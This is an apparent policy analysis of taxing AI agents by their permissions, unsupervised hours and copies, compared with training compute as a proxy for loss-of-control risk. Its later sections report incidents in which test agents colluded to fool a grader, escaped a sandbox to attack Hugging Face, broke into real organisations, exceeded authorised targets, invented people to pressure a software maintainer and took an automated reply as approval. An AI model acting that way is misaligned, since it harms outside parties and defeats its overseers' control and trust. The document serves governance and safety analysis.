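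A tax on hours alone works badly for an agent that runs for a long time but can do little harm. Anthropic had its model Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Checking whether computer systems were still working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. The scores are a language model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but the ordering by risk is believable. A tax on hours would reverse that ordering, charging a lot for a monitoring agent that runs constantly and little for an agent that handles sodium for a few minutes.

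### Copies

The last unit is the instance, or running copy. The tax could charge deployers for the maximum number of copies they allow to run at once. Twenty copies can repeat a mistake twenty times as quickly as one, and the shop's manager cannot read twenty logs. The copies are also likely to fail together. Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it.

In a Bloomberg Government interview about AI taxes, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked, "What counts as one robot?" He added that a tax is in trouble if nobody can identify its base. The problem is older than AI agents. Bruegel (2021), a European think tank, noted that factories do not replace workers with robots one for one. But an inspector can at least count factory robots, because they are fixed in place.

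The first difficulty is how to count sub-agents. If the shop's agent compares prices at fifty suppliers by starting a helper for each, that could count as one instance or fifty-one. NIST's list of tools includes sub-agents alongside calendars and phone calls, so a company could declare a single instance with a single tool. A better rule would count a sub-agent as an instance if it can itself act outside the system. A helper that only reads a document and passes a summary back to the main agent would count as part of that agent.

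Some copies exist for only a few seconds. A thousand copies that last 3.6 seconds each add up to one hour of running time, whether they run one after another or all at once, but running all at once may be enough to overwhelm a supplier's website. A tax on total instance-hours would be the same in both cases, while a tax on the peak number of copies would be as high for the brief burst as for a thousand copies that run permanently. Taxing the maximum number that the software permits, however often the company reaches it, would at least be consistent with the treatment of spending limits.

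In the opposite case, one instance does many jobs. A single agent can hold five hundred customer conversations by answering each in turn. It may even do several things at once. In one arrangement that Mak and colleagues tested, the model writes a short program that can use several tools in parallel. A company with one busy instance could therefore do as much good or harm as a company with fifty mostly idle ones, and pay a fiftieth of the tax.

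The provider can't always count the agents either. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from customers' software belong to the same agent session. A thousand requests might come from one agent or from a thousand, so the deployer would have to report the number.

Taxing tokens would avoid the question, because the total is roughly the same whether one copy does the work or ten share it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax, though to address AI's economic effects rather than loss of control. They concede that tokens are "not a standard unit of measurement", since the same sentence produces different counts in different models and languages, and they propose separate rates for different families of models. Tokens are still easier to count than instances, but they are a poor base for a tax aimed at loss of control because, as noted earlier, a harmless agent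 can use a great many.

### Adding and multiplying

None of these units works alone, so a levy would have to combine them. The simplest methods are to add them up or to multiply them, and the choice makes a large difference. To compare the two, take three invented deployments, this time in dollars:

- Deployment A is a reply drafter. Fifty copies write answers to customers, and a person approves every reply before it goes out.
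- Deployment B is a coding agent. Five copies write and test code in a sandbox that can download approved software, and a person reviews the work every 45 minutes.
- Deployment C is a purchasing agent. Twenty copies browse suppliers' websites with the company's passwords and buy stock. Each may spend $10,000 a day, and a person checks them once every 24 hours.

Let w be the tool class, S the daily spending limit of each instance in thousands of dollars, H the unsupervised hours between reviews, and N the number of instances. The additive levy is 100w + 10S + 10H + 5N dollars. These rates, like the deployments, are invented. The alternative formula, (w + S) × H × N, multiplies the terms and gives a number of points.

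| Deployment | w | S | H | N | Additive levy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reply drafter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | $250 | 0 |
| B: coding agent | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 5 | $132.50 | 3.75 |
| C: purchasing agent | 3 | 10 | 24 | 20 | $740 | 6,240 |

The additive levy taxes C the most, as it should, but it charges the harmless drafter almost twice as much as the coding agent. All of A's $250 comes from its fifty copies, at $5 each. The company could reduce the bill by running fewer copies, but that would slow down its replies without making anyone safer.

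Changing the rates doesn't solve this. At $2 an instance, A would owe $100 and B $117.50, which looks right. But adding ten more drafters to A would raise its tax to $120, again more than B's. Whatever the rate per instance, the tax on a large enough group of harmless agents will exceed the tax on a small group of risky ones.

Adding up a separate charge for each permission assumes that a permission does the same harm whatever other permissions the agent has. One more unsupervised hour costs $10 whether the agent is testing code or spending money. That would be correct if the harms arose separately, as when a lorry wears out the road and also makes noise. But the harm from one of an agent's permissions depends on the others. An extra hour matters because of what the agent can do during it, and an extra copy because of what that copy can reach.

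The product reflects this, since one more hour between reviews adds 260 points for C (13 × 20), only 5 for B (1 × 5), and nothing for A. One copy that runs for 24 hours also scores the same as 24 copies that run for an hour each, if they have the same tools and limits. Under the additive levy, the time and copies would cost $245 in the first case and $130 in the second. The government would still need to choose a tax rate per point. At ten cents a point, C would owe $624 and B about 38 cents.

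But the product also depends on strong assumptions. It adds tools and money inside the bracket, so one step up in tool class counts the same as $1,000 of daily spending. An agent that can only pay a fixed list of suppliers, up to $10,000 a day, is in Class 2, so it scores 12 before the multiplication. An agent with no budget that can run any code on the open internet scores 3. This treats the payment agent as four times as risky, and few security engineers would agree.

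Multiplying by the number of copies assumes that twenty copies cause twenty times the expected harm of one. Shared faults alone don't make this assumption wrong, since the expected total is the same even if the losses all arrive on the same day. But the formula would set the tax too low if copies acting together could cause harm that no single copy could. Stein gives the example of agents flooding emergency phone lines, but notes that such risks are still mostly theoretical.

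The charge is also zero if any factor outside the bracket is zero. The charge for Deployment A is zero because a person approves every reply. If the staff click "approve" without reading, the agent is in effect sending emails by itself for an eight-hour working day. It would then be a Class 2 agent with H at 8, and its score would rise from 0 to 800.

Very short gaps between reviews cause a similar problem. If someone checked C every minute, its score would fall from 6,240 to about 4.3, roughly the same as B's. Yet an agent can spend $10,000 in a few seconds. Frequent reviews limit harm that builds up over time but do little about harm that happens at once. The levy might need a separate charge for the largest single action an agent can take without approval.

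The product also works badly for long runs in a sandbox. A laboratory might leave ten copies running for thirty days (720 hours) in a sandbox that it says is sealed. If the tax authority is unconvinced and puts them in Class 1, the product is 7,200 points, more than for the purchasing agent that spends real money. If the authority accepts that the sandbox is sealed, the class is 0 and so is the tax, and the laboratory has no reason to shorten the run or use fewer copies in case the seal fails. The additive levy does not solve this, since the hours alone would cost $7,200 in either class.

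A fractional class might be the best compromise. If the agents have a 1% chance of escaping the sandbox and acting freely, which is Class 3, the expected class is 0.03 and the product is 216 points. At a 10% chance, the product is 2,160. The tax would then depend mostly on an estimate of how likely an escape is, and on how good the model is at finding ways out, which neither formula includes.

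## Permissions and compute as proxies for loss-of-control risk

A tax on permissions is worth having only if agents with wider permissions are more dangerous. Its main rival is a tax on training compute, which regulators already treat as a rough guide to risk. The argument for permissions has three premises and a conclusion:

- An AI agent needs some access to the world to do serious harm.
- Permissions supply that access or widen it.
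- Permissions differ between deployments of the same model, while training compute does not.
- Permissions therefore carry information about risk that training compute lacks.

An agent that only drafts replies for the furniture shop has no tools, but it might still persuade an employee to install a program on the company's server. This is consistent with the premise that harm needs access if the conversation counts as a form of access, since it lets the agent use the employee's permissions instead of its own. The tax doesn't cover this kind of access, however, because drafting is in Class 0 and is untaxed. Persuasion is still slower and less reliable than direct access, because the employee may refuse or check with a colleague, whereas an agent with its own password can install the program at once.

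An agent may also gain access that nobody granted. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, includes this among seven warning signs of loss of control. Its examples are agents that get into restricted systems, obtain higher permissions or recruit people to help them, and it reports signs of this kind both in experiments and in real use. The permissions a deployer grants matter less if agents can gain others on their own. Narrow permissions still lower the risk, though by less for a model that is good at breaking out, because an agent has to start with the access it was given. An agent that can run any code on a connected computer can search for a weak password for hours, while one whose only tool takes an order number and a refund amount has almost no way to search.

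Permissions probably follow capability only loosely, so a tax authority would learn more by asking about an agent's permissions than by guessing them from its model. Two shops can run the same model with different refund limits, and Anthropic's figures for its coding agent show that experienced users let it act without approvals about twice as often as new users. Stix and colleagues do expect companies to give more capable systems broader permissions, because such systems can do more valuable work with them. If only the strongest models had wide permissions, the tax authority would learn little by asking.

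Even if all three premises hold, other differences between companies might matter far more. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) looks at AI developers that use agents for their own coding and research. It finds risks in reviewers who trust AI-written code too readily, monitoring that misses some activity, and oversight that weakens over time. Two companies may give the same model the same permissions, but one may read its agent's logs every morning while the other has not read them for months.

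Careful companies may grant their AI agents the widest permissions because they can catch mistakes. A simple comparison might then link wide permissions to fewer accidents, even though widening a given company's permissions could raise its risk. A government needs to know that effect to set a tax, so it has to compare companies with similar oversight.

So the argument establishes that permissions carry some information about risk, without establishing how much.

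### Which losses of control depend on permissions

Stix and colleagues went through 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. They propose three degrees, according to how badly an event hurts people and how hard it is to stop:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
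- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. The figure is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Of their 12 priced scenarios, eight are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation, so they reserve the term "loss of control" for the two higher degrees. By their standard, a shop agent that keeps paying refunds after the manager tries to stop it has only deviated.

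Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic damage to measure both severity and persistence, so the scale can't distinguish a huge disaster that ends quickly from a smaller one that nobody can stop.

Permissions are probably most informative about deviations. If the software enforces the £50 limit, the shop's agent can't pay out more than £10,000 a day, whichever model it runs on. A weaker model might even be more dangerous here, since it makes more mistakes. But a tax is also least necessary for deviations, because the shop bears much of the loss itself and small accidents happen often enough for an insurer to keep records of them.

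In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks the administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing work at hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. A tax authority could learn something about this risk by asking which agents can change administrators' accounts. It would also need to know where those agents work, because the same permission is far more dangerous in a hospital network than in a furniture shop. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes contexts. The risk also depends on whether the model is capable enough to resist removal. Permissions therefore help indicate the risk of bounded loss of control, but mainly in combination with context and capability. A tax is also more useful here than for deviations, because few companies could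 pay for $1.4 billion of damage afterwards.

Permissions are least informative about strict loss of control, because a system able to cause human extinction could very likely get past a payment limit. Stix and colleagues accept that restricting permissions may work today and in the near future but not in the long run, because more advanced systems might talk people into lifting the restrictions or find ways around them. They warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough capability and access that a single malfunction could lead to disaster. Apollo Research's definition also covers a system that could acquire the access by itself. Two agents could therefore both be in that state but have very different written permissions, so a tax on permissions would charge them very different amounts.

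### Tools and oversight in the EU's code of practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, already specifies which features of an AI system count as sources of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most powerful models and names loss of control as one of four risks that their providers must assess.

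The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources". It lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to them as an affordance. Autonomy also appears twice, as the capability to operate autonomously and as the level of human oversight. The affordances also include running many copies in parallel and the vulnerability of the environment a model might affect. Of the four kinds of permission a deployer can set, only spending money is missing.

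The Code supports the view that what a model can do and what people let it do are separate sources of risk. It is weaker support for a tax on permissions, because it gives no weights that would let a provider work out whether an extra tool matters more than an extra hour without supervision. The possible causes of loss of control it describes also mostly concern the model itself, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.

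The duties also fall on providers. A provider must test its model with tools like those customers are likely to give it, and must record what it knows about how products use the model. It need not find out whether a furniture shop has a refund limit, and the shop has no duties under the Code.

### What training compute can predict

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. An inspector can later check the figure against the company's records, so compute does well on Faivre and Cen's condition that a tax base be verifiable. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. And because few companies can afford the largest training runs, a tax authority would have only a few returns to check, instead of one from every business that uses an agent.

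These advantages explain why regulators like compute as a proxy. The AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, or basic arithmetic steps. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and training GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules with such thresholds and finds that all of them apply to training and none to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs.

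Researchers were arguing about compute thresholds before 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an early critic, Hooker, who called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Defenders answered that a threshold was a practical first filter if regulators also tested models' capabilities and monitored them after release. Both positions were reasonable at the time, but developers have since found more ways to improve a model without a larger training run.

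Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. A tax on training compute would therefore have been lower for GPT-5, even though coding is one of the skills an agent would need to escape control.

The reason is how OpenAI divided compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Post-training then improves it with feedback and practice problems. Developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found post-training methods that let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.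 With the new methods, developers could spend the same $2 million on post-training and only $20 million on pre-training. A tax proportional to those costs would fall by almost 90%, though the model would be no less capable.

Epoch AI says its figures are rough, and it expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception. But a compute tax would have put two consecutive flagship models in the wrong order and encouraged the switch to post-training, which does nothing for safety.

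Developers have other ways to get more capability from less training compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

A company can also let a finished model think longer before it answers, which needs no extra training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a better measure of capability, a weighted sum of the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of inference compute. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute would get the same score if it used ten times as much compute to run. The formula is imperfect, and it would make the tax harder to collect because the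 deployer often chooses how long a model thinks. The tax authority would need figures from deployers as well as from the few companies that train models.

Even the number of companies that train models could grow. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates a developer that splits one training run across many groups of chips, each below the size that inspectors would monitor under proposed hardware rules. It estimates that 101 such groups could match the training compute of GPT-4. Capable models also spread quickly after training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that whatever the best models can do, open models that run on a personal computer can probably do within a year.

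There is also some doubt about which compute to count. For example, if a large model writes training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one. Epoch AI cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which a tax on final training runs would leave out.

Training compute is still a quick way to tell a leading model from a small one of the same generation, but it is much worse at ranking leading models against each other, and it can't distinguish between two deployments of one model. Capability tests would be a more direct measure, but Stix and colleagues describe disagreement about which capabilities matter. A tax authority might have to settle for sorting models into "strong" and "weak".

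### How much of the ideal tax a proxy achieves

Permissions and compute are both flawed proxies for loss-of-control risk. A tax on a flawed proxy charges some products more than the ideal corrective tax would, and others less. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020) showed that R², a common regression statistic, can measure the welfare lost to these errors, which gives economists a way to compare proxies.

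R² is the share of the variation in harm accounted for by the straight line that best predicts harm from the proxy, from 0 for none to 1 for all. That line minimises the sum of the squared errors, and the loss from a wrong tax also grows with the square of the error. A tax that is wrong by £2 instead of £1 causes four times the loss, because it distorts twice as many decisions and the average loss on each is twice as large. The line is therefore also the best tax based on that proxy.

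The result compares the proxy tax with a flat tax that charges every product the average harm. If R² is 0.4, the proxy tax achieves 40% of the improvement that would come from replacing the flat tax with the ideal one. This holds under three assumptions:

- The harm from one unit of each product stays the same whatever the tax.
- Demand changes in a straight line as the tax changes.
- Buyers' responses are unrelated to the errors in the tax. In particular, close substitutes do not tend to have similar errors or opposite ones.

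In a 2018 version of the paper, Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to American fuel-economy rules, which work like a tax on cars that burn more petrol per mile. Two models with the same rating can produce very different amounts of carbon dioxide over their lifetimes, because people drive some models much further than others before scrapping them. The R² between fuel use per mile and lifetime emissions was 0.29, so by this measure, rules that ignore how far cars travel achieve only 29% of the possible gain.

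The same calculation works for AI agents, although we have to invent the harm figures. Suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of agent. A strong model with wide permissions causes 8 units of expected harm to outsiders. A strong model with narrow permissions causes 1 unit, as does a weak model with wide permissions. A weak model with narrow permissions causes none. The table shows the best tax on each kind of agent for a given tax base.

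| Tax base | Strong, wide (harm 8) | Strong, narrow (harm 1) | Weak, wide (harm 1) | Weak, narrow (harm 0) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat tax) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Permissions | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Capability | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Both, added | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.78 |
| Marker for "strong and wide" | 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Under the flat tax, the squared errors add up to 41. A tax on permissions charges 4.5 (the average of 8 and 1) for wide permissions and 0.5 for narrow ones. Its squared errors add up to 25, so R² is 1 − 25/41, or 0.39. A tax on capability gives the same R² because the invented harms are symmetrical.

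An R² of 0.39 is better than it sounds because it measures improvement over a flat tax, which already does some good. With no tax at all, the squared errors would be 66. If the four kinds of agent respond equally to price and are not substitutes for one another, a tax on permissions achieves 62% of the gain from moving from no tax to the ideal tax.

Adding a charge for capability to a charge for permissions doubles R² to 0.78, but the most dangerous agent still pays 6.5 instead of 8, and the harmless one receives a subsidy of 1.5. A simple marker is more accurate and needs less information. It charges 8 to agents that combine a strong model with wide permissions and 0.67 to all others. This works because most of the harm in the example comes from that combination.

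The comparison changes if the tax covers only strong models. Capability no longer varies, so permissions explain the whole difference between 8 and 1. Only two kinds of agent remain, however, so any other feature that separates them would explain the difference equally well. This may be closer to the choice a government faces, since it could exempt weak models and then decide how much to tax the rest.

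Different assumptions about harm can reverse the result. Suppose strong models can get around almost any restriction, so that a strong model with narrow permissions does 7 units of harm instead of 1. The R² for permissions then falls to 0.02, and the R² for capability rises to 0.98. Even the marker's R² is only 0.43, because it undercharges the strong model with narrow permissions. If the main concern is strict loss of control, the harms are probably more like these, which favors taxing capability.

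### Taxing capability and permissions together

The tie between permissions and capability also depends on the assumption about substitutes, which is doubtful for AI agents. The shop can narrow its agent's permissions in a minute, so wide and narrow versions of the agent are very close substitutes. With the original harms, a tax on capability undercharges the strong agent with wide permissions by 3.5 and overcharges the same agent with narrow permissions by 3.5. The shop would pay 4.5 either way, so it would save no tax by restoring its £50 limit.

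In the extreme case, every company keeps its model and chooses only between wide and narrow permissions, so all that matters is how much tax it saves by choosing narrow ones. The ideal saving is 7 for a strong model and 1 for a weak one. A tax on permissions offers a saving of 4 for both, which is off by 3 each time, so its squared errors add up to 18. A flat tax and a tax on capability offer no saving, so the squared errors of each add up to 50. The tax on permissions therefore achieves 64% of the possible gain over a flat tax, and the tax on capability achieves none. If companies instead kept their permissions and chose only the model, the tax on capability would achieve 64% and the tax on permissions none. Real companies can change both, but a shop that has tested its agent for months may be slower to replace the model than to change a limit.

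The marker achieves about 98% of the gain in either case. That favours a joint base, in which wide permissions are taxed heavily on a strong model and lightly on a weak one. The formula for Deployments A, B and C multiplied tools, money, time and copies but left out the model, which could be added as another factor. If that factor were 1 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one, the purchasing agent's score would stay at 6,240 points on a strong model and fall to 624 on a weak one. Training compute could give a first estimate of the factor, and capability tests could correct it for models like GPT-5. Because the factor would be the same for every customer, a regulator could assess it once and publish it, and the shop would only have to report its own settings.

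However, the case for multiplying depends on the invented harms. If a strong model with wide permissions did 3 units of harm instead of 8, adding the two charges would give an R² of 0.95, while the marker would give only 0.86.

To replace the invented numbers, a government would need a sample of real deployments that records the model, its permissions, the quality of oversight and the losses to outsiders, including the many cases where nothing went wrong. Under the EU's Code, providers already report serious incidents, within two days if a model has helped to disrupt critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must give the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause. The Code does not specifically require them to report the agent's permissions, so a regulator would have to add that requirement. It would also need to know how many agents of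 each kind are running in order to calculate accident rates.

Researchers could give a strong model and a weak one the same tasks in a simulated company, each with wide and then narrow permissions. Measuring the damage in all four cases, with supervision held constant, would estimate the four harms directly, at least for accidents that a simulation can reproduce. Jacobsen and colleagues show that the calculation should give more weight to the kinds of agent for which companies respond more strongly to the tax.

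But there are no past losses from bounded or strict loss of control to put into the regression, so the figure for a strong model with wide permissions would have to come largely from expert judgement. In the example, that one figure accounts for almost three-quarters of the variation the tax is meant to explain.

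## Evidence from tests and incidents involving AI agents

The closest thing to a record of such losses is a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their deployers meant to allow. In several, agents broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to their task. Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking skill, so their deployers were AI companies and a government institute rather than ordinary businesses.

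An incident is useful evidence about the tax only if people outside the company that deployed the agent can find out what the company meant to allow, what the set-up actually allowed, and what the agent did.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI gave each agent a sandboxed computer with tools such as a command line. The agents could install software, but only from a store inside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its controls were supposed to isolate the models from the internet. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart from each other.

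*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software store. To do this, they needed only permission to install software. Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that marked their answers.

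Some agents then exploited an unknown flaw in the store to get onto the internet. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the marking worked. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 worker servers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private collections of code. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

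A sandbox with few outside connections is in Class 1 on the scale of tool classes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents over several days. If 10,000 of them ran at once, with a day between reviews, the multiplied levy would come to 240,000 points, or $24,000 at ten cents a point. The purchasing agent that spends real money scored only 6,240. So the levy would have rated this deployment as very risky even though the class was wrong, because the number of copies and hours also raises the score. But if OpenAI had persuaded the tax authority that the sandbox was sealed, the class would have been 0, making the tax 0 as well.

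The levy may still give too little weight to copies. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that gave the rest information. Stein described harms that need many agents as mostly theoretical, but this is a real example. A formula that charges a thousand copies a thousand times as much as one will undercharge agents that can cooperate like this.

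### Internet connections left open

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. A later Anthropic assessment adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

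The instructions told each agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The agents did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. One agent published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Another agent's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, so the agent attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

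This is a real instance of the earlier case in which an engineer mistypes a network setting. A tax on written permissions would have charged nothing for the open connection. A tax that recognises only limits enforced by software would have put the agents in Class 3, but neither company could have declared the connection because neither knew about it. Anthropic would also have owed no back tax, because it found the mistake before an inspector did. The rule is meant to work this way, but Anthropic began looking only after another company's disclosure, and it found the January incident in August.

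The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in July, but it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by agents based on seven models, on two simulated networks. For these runs, AISI switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

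In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

A tax might have helped more in this case than in any of the others. AISI knew the connection was open and could have restricted it, since it already used finer network controls in all its other tests. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A charge on every run with open internet access would have given it a regular reason to reconsider.

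Much less is public about an incident in Australia. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) mentions that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. The article does not report what OpenAI meant the agent to do or which permissions the agent had, so nobody can work out a tax from it.

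The table shows roughly which tool class each agent would have been in under three versions of the tax.

| Incident | Taxing what the deployer intended | Recognising only limits that software enforced | Taxing what the agents could actually reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's tests | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| AISI's July test | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Medicare | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

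The middle version is a compromise between written permission and effective access. It would have classified Anthropic's and AISI's agents correctly. It would have misclassified the agents in the Hugging Face incident, by far the largest, because software enforced their limit until they found a flaw in it.

### Different models in the same test

In AISI's July test, every agent had the same open connection, whichever model it ran on, so a tax on permissions would not have distinguished between them. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs.

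The true gap could be smaller. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and advice online that later agents found and used.

In September, AISI reported on a simulation of the same kind of attack, called a supply chain attack because it corrupts software that other people rely on. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says the agents worked in a sandbox without internet access and with the classifiers off, and received a summary of earlier failed attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

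If all three models had the same permissions, a tax on permissions would miss an almost fivefold difference between Astra and Sol. They plausibly did, since AISI compared them in the same set of simulations, but the published accounts don't confirm it. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automated reply that left the decision to its judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a person. The other models never asked, so they never got the reply. The reply may account for some of the gap, but a tax authority shouldn't treat it as approval, because no person gave it.

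Anthropic made a similar comparison by rebuilding the malicious package scenario as a simulation and running several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to about 30% of the time.

It would be hard to agree on a tax factor for how a model tends to behave, because OpenAI's tests rank Astra and Sol the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in simulated office work. OpenAI has an interest in its newest model looking safe, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because Astra may be more careful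 in ordinary work and more reckless when it's stuck on a hacking task. If so, a regulator would need a different factor for each kind of work.

A tax factor based on capability alone could raise the tax on safer models. This would happen if Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are more capable than Mythos 5 as well as better behaved.

### When agents exceed what they were granted

The central objection to taxing written permissions is that loss of control is partly a matter of agents doing more than their deployers allowed. If the shop's agent pays every refund it is allowed to, the shop may lose money, but the manager is still in control and can lower the limit. She loses control when the agent pays refunds she has forbidden. The tax would therefore apply to permitted actions and miss the forbidden ones, which would do the worst harm. OpenAI never gave its agents permission to attack Hugging Face, so a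 tax on written permissions would not have covered the attack.

An agent still has to start from the access it actually has, and this limits what it can reach. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In AISI's July test, no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, perhaps because the open connection made that unnecessary. In both cases, closing the connection would probably have protected the outsiders, whatever the model's tendencies.

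The reply is weaker in the Hugging Face case. Those agents also started with a permission, but only to install software, which many programming agents need to do. A tax high enough to make companies remove that permission would stop a great deal of harmless work.

How much an agent can do with the access it is given also depends on the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI test, published in December, in which models had to take control of the research systems in a well-defended simulated company. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were assigned to break in, so the test measured skill, not obedience. The results suggest that a network connection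 nearly useless to one model can be enough for another to take over. However, AISI had misconfigured the network, which gave the models more access at the start than it intended. The simulated company also had no security staff to respond, so a real one might have held out better.

Using a sandbox's record could strengthen the tax. OpenAI had warnings before July's attack. Agents took over the software store in late June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, made repairs, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began to get out through a different flaw.

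The tax could allow for this with the fractional class described earlier. If the June break-in had led the tax authority to raise its estimate of the chance of escape from 1% to 50%, the class would have risen from 0.03 to 1.5, and the bill would have been fifty times as high. An annual tax would have been far too slow to affect a decision OpenAI made in two days, though it could make a company think harder about the next year's tests. Raising the tax after a break-in would also give companies a reason to keep quiet about break-ins.

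Written limits have some effect on agents. AISI rewrote its instructions for the September simulation to state that only certain local systems were in scope, and Astra then completed full attacks only occasionally. When Anthropic replayed one of its incidents and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, its Opus 4.7 model went ahead much less often. In a similar experiment, Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. So deployers are right to write clear instructions, but a tax discount for doing so would be the same whether or not the model obeyed them.

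### Gaps in the record

All the agents that broke into real systems had internet access or found a way to get it. An agent can't break into outsiders' computers without reaching them, so this would be true of any set of break-ins and is not good evidence for taxing internet access.

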